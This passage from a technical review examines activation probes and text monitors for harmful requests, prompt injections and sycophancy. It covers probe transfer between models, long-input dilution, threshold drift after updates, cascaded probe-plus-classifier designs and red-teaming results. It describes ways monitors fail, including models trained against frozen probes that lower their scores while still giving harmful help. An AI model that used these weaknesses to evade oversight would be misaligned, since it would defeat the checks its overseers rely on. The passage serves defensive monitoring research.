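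Alpman and Altun trained a much simpler regression to predict only the old probe's score from the new model's activations. With SQuAD sentences as anchors, it did worse than the rotation (0.85 against 0.88 on average), but the two methods tied at 0.90 when the anchors were examples from the tasks. A rotation's advantage may therefore be largest when the anchors differ from the traffic that the probe has to monitor.

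### The disagreement about relative representations

Bakker and Louizos report that their probes kept at least 85% of above-chance performance on average. When Alpman and Altun applied the same method to their four main tasks, the probes kept 52%.

| Method | AUROC over four tasks | Harmful XSTest requests caught at about 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Angles, logistic probe | 0.71 | 6% |
| Angles, mean-difference probe | 0.71 | 41% |
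| Rotation, logistic probe | 0.82 | 51% |
| Rotation, mean-difference probe | 0.88 | 81% |

A coding error is an unlikely explanation, because probes on angles worked well within a single model in Alpman and Altun's version, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98. Differences in activation size between layers explain a little of the gap. Scaling the layers' vectors to the same length before joining them raised the logistic probe's AUROC to 0.735. Subtracting the anchors' average lowered it to 0.694, so a constant shift probably wasn't the main problem in this test.

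The anchors may explain more of the difference between the two papers' results. Bakker and Louizos took them from each task's training data, while Alpman and Altun used SQuAD sentences, which come from Wikipedia. Moschella and colleagues had recommended anchors from every class in a classification task. An encyclopaedia sentence may be about equally far from a harmful request and a harmless one that sounds alarming, so its angle to a request contains little information about harm. Bakker and Louizos also used labelled data to choose the best of several source models, and the two papers tested different models.

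The evidence favours the rotation for an operator who has only neutral text. The rotation also needs only about 7 kilobytes of memory per probe, compared with 148 megabytes for the stored anchors. Neither paper compares the two methods using anchors from the task itself, so it is still unclear which works better in that case. Alpman and Altun tested such anchors only with the rotation and the score regression.

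### Do the probes only show that both models read the same text?

Whether a request is harmful depends only on its text, and both models receive the same text. A probe moved from one model to the other could therefore identify harmful requests correctly without detecting anything about the new model's own decisions.

A moved probe might simply detect certain words. Alpman and Altun tested this by comparing moved probes with two text classifiers, one trained on word counts and the other on sentence embeddings. Both classifiers did slightly better than the probes when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, with AUROCs above 0.99 on one prompt-injection dataset. On prompt injections from another source, the word-count classifier scored 0.59, the embedding classifier 0.79 and the moved logistic probe 0.85. On 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the text classifiers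 raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the moved probe on none. So the probes detect more than vocabulary, although a large safety classifier would have been harder to beat.

The work of Zhou and colleagues also suggests that models trained on different texts can share ways of representing meaning, not just word patterns. Each of their models was trained on a single language, with no texts in common, yet a rotation fitted on translated sentences matched their activations. When they put a rotated activation from the English model into the German model, it usually raised the probability of the answer from the English prompt.

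The other version is more serious for monitoring. Two models may represent a request's meaning in the same way and still respond differently, so the useful cases are those where their behaviour differs. Of the trivia tasks, predicting which option the model will choose looks most like a test of behaviour. After a move, the AUROC on two-option TruthfulQA questions averaged 0.983 across the six models. That average implies at least about 0.90 even for Llama-3.2-3B, which was right only 56% of the time, so these probes don't just predict the correct answer. But they read the activation immediately before the model prints its choice, so an operator could wait one more token and read the answer directly.

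The mathematics result is ambiguous too, because a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, so a probe could predict failure by detecting difficulty. Alpman and Altun's probes distinguished hard from easy problems before the model had written anything, with an AUROC close to 0.79. Bakker and Louizos's moved probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78. The similar numbers make it plausible that difficulty explains the result, but they don't prove it, because the labels and models differ.

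Sycophancy is a better test. Each label recorded whether the new model changed its answer to agree with a user's bias. Logistic probes scored 0.82 when trained on the new model and 0.62 when moved from another model. Mean-difference probes scored 0.78 and 0.71, respectively. The test covered four models and 32 claims.

Alpman and Altun separated two causes of this fall. They first used the old model's activations to predict the new model's behaviour, which shows how much of the fall comes from the models behaving differently. They then moved the probe to the new model's activations.

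| Prompts and probe | Old model's activations and behaviour | Old model's activations, new model's behaviour | Moved probe, new model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, mean difference | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| All prompts, logistic | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| User's view opposes both models, mean difference | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| User's view opposes both models, logistic | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

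When the user's view opposed both models' own answers, nearly all of the mean-difference probe's loss in performance came from the models behaving differently, rather than from the move itself. The models agreed on whether to give in for 70% of these prompts, compared with roughly 59% expected by chance. Over all the prompts, a larger share of the loss came from the move, though the uncertainty is large.

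A probe that predicts when the old model gives in can transfer correctly and still monitor the new model poorly, because its labels describe the old model's behaviour. Better alignment between the two models' activations wouldn't solve this.

### When refitting is better

Moving a probe to a new model saves labelling, so its value depends on how many labelled examples a probe trained on the new model would need to perform equally well. Alpman and Altun trained probes on the new models with small numbers of labelled examples and estimated how many they needed to match a moved mean-difference probe.

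| Task | One old model | Several old models, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4 or fewer | 6 |
| hh-rlhf | 19 | More than 64 |
| TruthfulQA | 21 | 27 |
| MATH-500 | 57 | More than 64 |

These estimates are rough. Another run gave 28 instead of 19 for hh-rlhf and 13 instead of 21 for TruthfulQA. Performance changes slowly as labels are added, so a small difference in AUROC can change the estimate a lot. Still, with one old model, a moved probe was worth fewer than 60 labels on all four tasks.

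That saves only a little if the old training texts still exist, because the operator can refit a probe for an input property with the old labels, as Alpman and Altun recommend.

Transfer is more useful when the old texts are no longer available. A company may have deleted them, privacy rules may prevent it from sharing them, or they may belong to an outside supplier. A moved probe can then work from the first day, while the operator collects examples for a better one. Combining it with a few new labels may not help. When Alpman and Altun started training from the moved direction, with up to 16 labels, the resulting probe clearly beat both alternatives on only one of the four tasks.

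An operator who replaces models often might also want to move a probe repeatedly. After two moves, with different sentences for each, the typical probe kept more than 95% of the above-chance performance it had after a direct move, but the worst kept only 47%. If the original model is still available, it would be safer to keep the original probe and fit a new rotation from that model each time.

For model behaviours such as sycophancy, the operator should label examples from the new model and refit the probe on them. The old probe may help find examples to label, but the sample should also include cases it scores low. Otherwise the new training set would leave out the behaviour the old probe misses.

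## How monitors hold up when inputs, models or training change

A probe that works well at first can fail later if users send inputs unlike its training examples, or if the developer updates the model or trains it in a way that rewards low monitor scores. A monitor can withstand one of these changes and fail under another, so good results on new inputs don't show that it will still work after an update.

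### Probes trained on artificial conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained them on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested how well the probes generalised to six existing datasets, including medical texts and conversations with tool calls. The probes read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

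The best probes ranked the conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Language models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

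Probes that used every token did best, and those that read only the last token did badly, although that method had worked well on Llorente-Saguer's short harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets clearly improved the probes, and with more, they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. An operator who can label a little of its own traffic should probably do so before paying for a larger monitor. Results on ordinary traffic may be worse, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from the tests.

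### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often test a probe on examples from the same datasets they used to train it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this overstates the probe's performance. The study used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including prompt injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless text. Fomin trained a linear probe on the residual stream using all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

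| Model | AUROC, same datasets in training and test | AUROC, test dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well by recognising the dataset. It might learn, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is harmless. This can explain only part of the gap in accuracy, because a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

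Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks on the Llama model and none on the smallest Qwen model. A method can therefore replicate well on average and still miss every attack of one type on a particular model.

Fomin also tested probes on sparse autoencoder features. On Llama these did worse than the probe on raw activations, with an AUROC of 0.838, but on Gemma they were more accurate (76% against 68%). To find features that depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

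retention = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature's weight is 2 with all the data and falls to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.2. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in Llama and 44% in Gemma had a retention below 0.5. The 0.5 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 gave shares from 14% to 56%.

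Removing these features from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation didn't close the gap either. So an operator probably can't fix the problem by inspecting the features and deleting suspicious ones.

Llama Guard, a text classifier, caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, while the Llama probe caught 65% at a similar false-alarm rate. Llama Guard did worse than the probe on instructions hidden in outside material, catching 27% compared with 53%, though the probe had the advantage of training on Fomin's other datasets.

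### Very long inputs

A monitor may also be used on inputs far longer than its training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts, to detect cyber misuse. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a prompt that contains a lot of code. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 99,900 harmless tokens score −1 each. With a threshold of 0, the probe would flag the harmful passage on its own, but it misses the passage in the full prompt, where the average is about −0.99.

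Using the highest token score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues used a probe that calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token has less influence, and a harmful passage keeps a high score no matter how much code surrounds it.

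| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
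| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The new design still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had disguised, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. The probes that Mishra and colleagues tested also had difficulty with reworded requests.

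Language models that review text also do worse on long inputs. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 could find dangerous actions in coding agents' transcripts. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when the actions occurred on their own. When harmless activity came both before and after the dangerous action, one model's detection rate fell to 5% unless it reasoned before answering.

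Reminding the reviewer throughout the transcript what to look for helped somewhat. Checking the transcript repeatedly as it grows also helped, but it may cause more false alarms. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The problem can start at much shorter lengths. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. Their transcripts all came from a single task involving bank transfers, so this reversal may not be typical.

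Some text monitors handle long transcripts much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, in which two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones. Because their scores on short transcripts did not predict this drop, an operator has to test a monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will read.

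### New versions of the same model

Updating a model can change the activations that a probe reads, even when the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the residual streams of two chat models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in up to twelve ways. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and combining fine-tuning with lower precision did so in 54%.

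The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels by matching the updated activations to the original ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was low, since a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

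A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* covers 16 public model updates, with each probe's threshold set for 1% false alarms on the old model. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No test's AUROC changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would have flagged none of these updates.

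Adding the same amount to every score can raise a monitor's false positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15%. The AUROC stays the same because the harmful requests' scores also rise by 1.3.

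The repair is easy if the operator has kept the harmless requests used to set the old threshold. Running them through the updated model and setting a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests in the study's first phase.

Matching the activations was less reliable for this purpose. The false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression, and in 13 with a rotation. An operator should therefore reset the threshold even after realigning a probe, and rerun some labelled harmful requests to check the hit rate.

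### A cheap probe first, then a language model

Because probes are cheap and seem to make different mistakes from text monitors, several designs combine the two. A probe scores every input, and a language model reviews only some of them. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

- below the lower one, the system accepts the probe's verdict that the input is harmless;
- above the upper one, it accepts the verdict that the input is harmful;
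- between them, it asks the language model.

Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues send a language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the two scores. The combination beat either monitor alone at various levels of compute, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. However, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median should be close to the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation would probably be clearly harmless, and the same rule would send the wrong cases for review. An operator should instead choose cases near the decision threshold.

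Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every part of it. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences, so standard training would push the score for those sentences towards 50%. Anthropic's researchers first average the scores over 16 tokens. They then weight each position's training loss by

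weight at position t = exp(scoreₜ) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe then incurs hardly any penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but a heavy penalty for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system added about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran one classifier on everything.

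People hired to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. An older Anthropic system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, equivalent to about four in 198,000. One instead of four could easily be luck, so the results are some evidence that the cheaper system isn't much weaker than the older one, but less evidence that it is stronger. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

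In a two-stage monitor, the language model can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe doesn't send to it. If the probe sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the language model, which confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A probe that averages all tokens might miss nearly every long attack. An operator therefore has to test the probe separately on the inputs that are hardest for it.

### Probes that do more work on doubtful cases

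Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, vary the effort without using a second model. Their probe starts with an ordinary linear score and can add terms that multiply parts of the activation together. The second stage computes

score₂ = linear score + Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hᵢ hⱼ

where h is the activation averaged over all tokens, and W holds a weight for each pair of coordinates. Later stages multiply three or more coordinates. Oldfield and colleagues keep the number of weights manageable by building W from a small set of directions.

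Products of activations can capture patterns that a linear probe can't. Suppose harmful requests have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one.

After each stage, the probe converts its score to a probability and stops if that probability falls outside a doubtful range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, the probe stops after the linear stage for a request at 0.97 but continues for one at 0.6. Oldfield and colleagues train the stages one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the first stage remains an ordinary linear probe.

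They tested this on harmful requests with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and types of harm, the full probe was up to 10% more accurate than a linear one. Stopping early gave about the same accuracy as always running every stage, and took only slightly more computation than the linear probe. But the later stages use the same averaged activation, so they probably wouldn't detect a short harmful passage whose signal was lost in the averaging. The check also ends if the first stage is confident but wrong, so later stages can't correct that mistake.

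### Training against a probe

A model optimised against a monitor can learn to lower its score without changing the behaviour the monitor should detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether this has to happen, and whether new probes still work after training. It used probes on the residual stream as the only signal for reducing harmful answers in two models and dishonest ones in a third. A separate penalty kept each model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

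With frozen probes, training drove the loss based on the probe's score to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help, and their score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40. Updating the probes during training substantially reduced harmful help. It also raised honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and changed the models' general abilities little.

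The models trained against harmfulness probes behaved better, but their replies weren't always good. They almost never refused openly, and instead often gave a harmless answer to a different question or produced broken text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models to see what remained detectable:

| Property | AUROC before training | AUROC of new probes after training with updated probes |
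|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.88–0.89 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

New harmfulness probes did about as well on the models trained against frozen probes, so those models still contained the information even though the frozen probes no longer gave a useful warning. A developer who uses a probe in training should therefore fit a separate one afterwards and use that for the alarm.

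These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the models remain easy to monitor in practice. The main test measured AUROC rather than the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate. It also used labelled replies from existing datasets, so a new probe might do worse on replies the trained model writes itself. On a separate honesty benchmark, the new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, though the original model's probe reached only 0.73. Training lasted at most 50 steps, and much longer training could have a different effect. Korbak and colleagues' similar worry about training a model's written reasoning is unresolved, and monitors of that reasoning already work less well on some recent models.

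### Levels with little evidence

Most of this evidence concerns monitors that read the residual stream or text. Of the studies above, only Fomin's tested learned features, and it covered new datasets but not model updates or training pressure. Tillman and Mossing's feature-based probes had also lost more accuracy than plain ones under some changes in the data. A model update may change how well the dictionary describes the activations, as well as the scores of the probe that reads its features, so evidence about plain probes may not apply to feature-based ones.

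None of these studies tested monitors that read single attention heads or neurons. The head-based monitors of Song, Zheng and their colleagues did worse on some unfamiliar data, and attackers sometimes evaded the one built by Qin and colleagues. Those results don't show how a head-based alarm would perform on a million-token input, or with an old threshold after an update. There is even less evidence about neuron-based alarms. The lack of reported failures for heads and neurons mostly reflects a lack of tests, so it is weak evidence that these monitors are robust.
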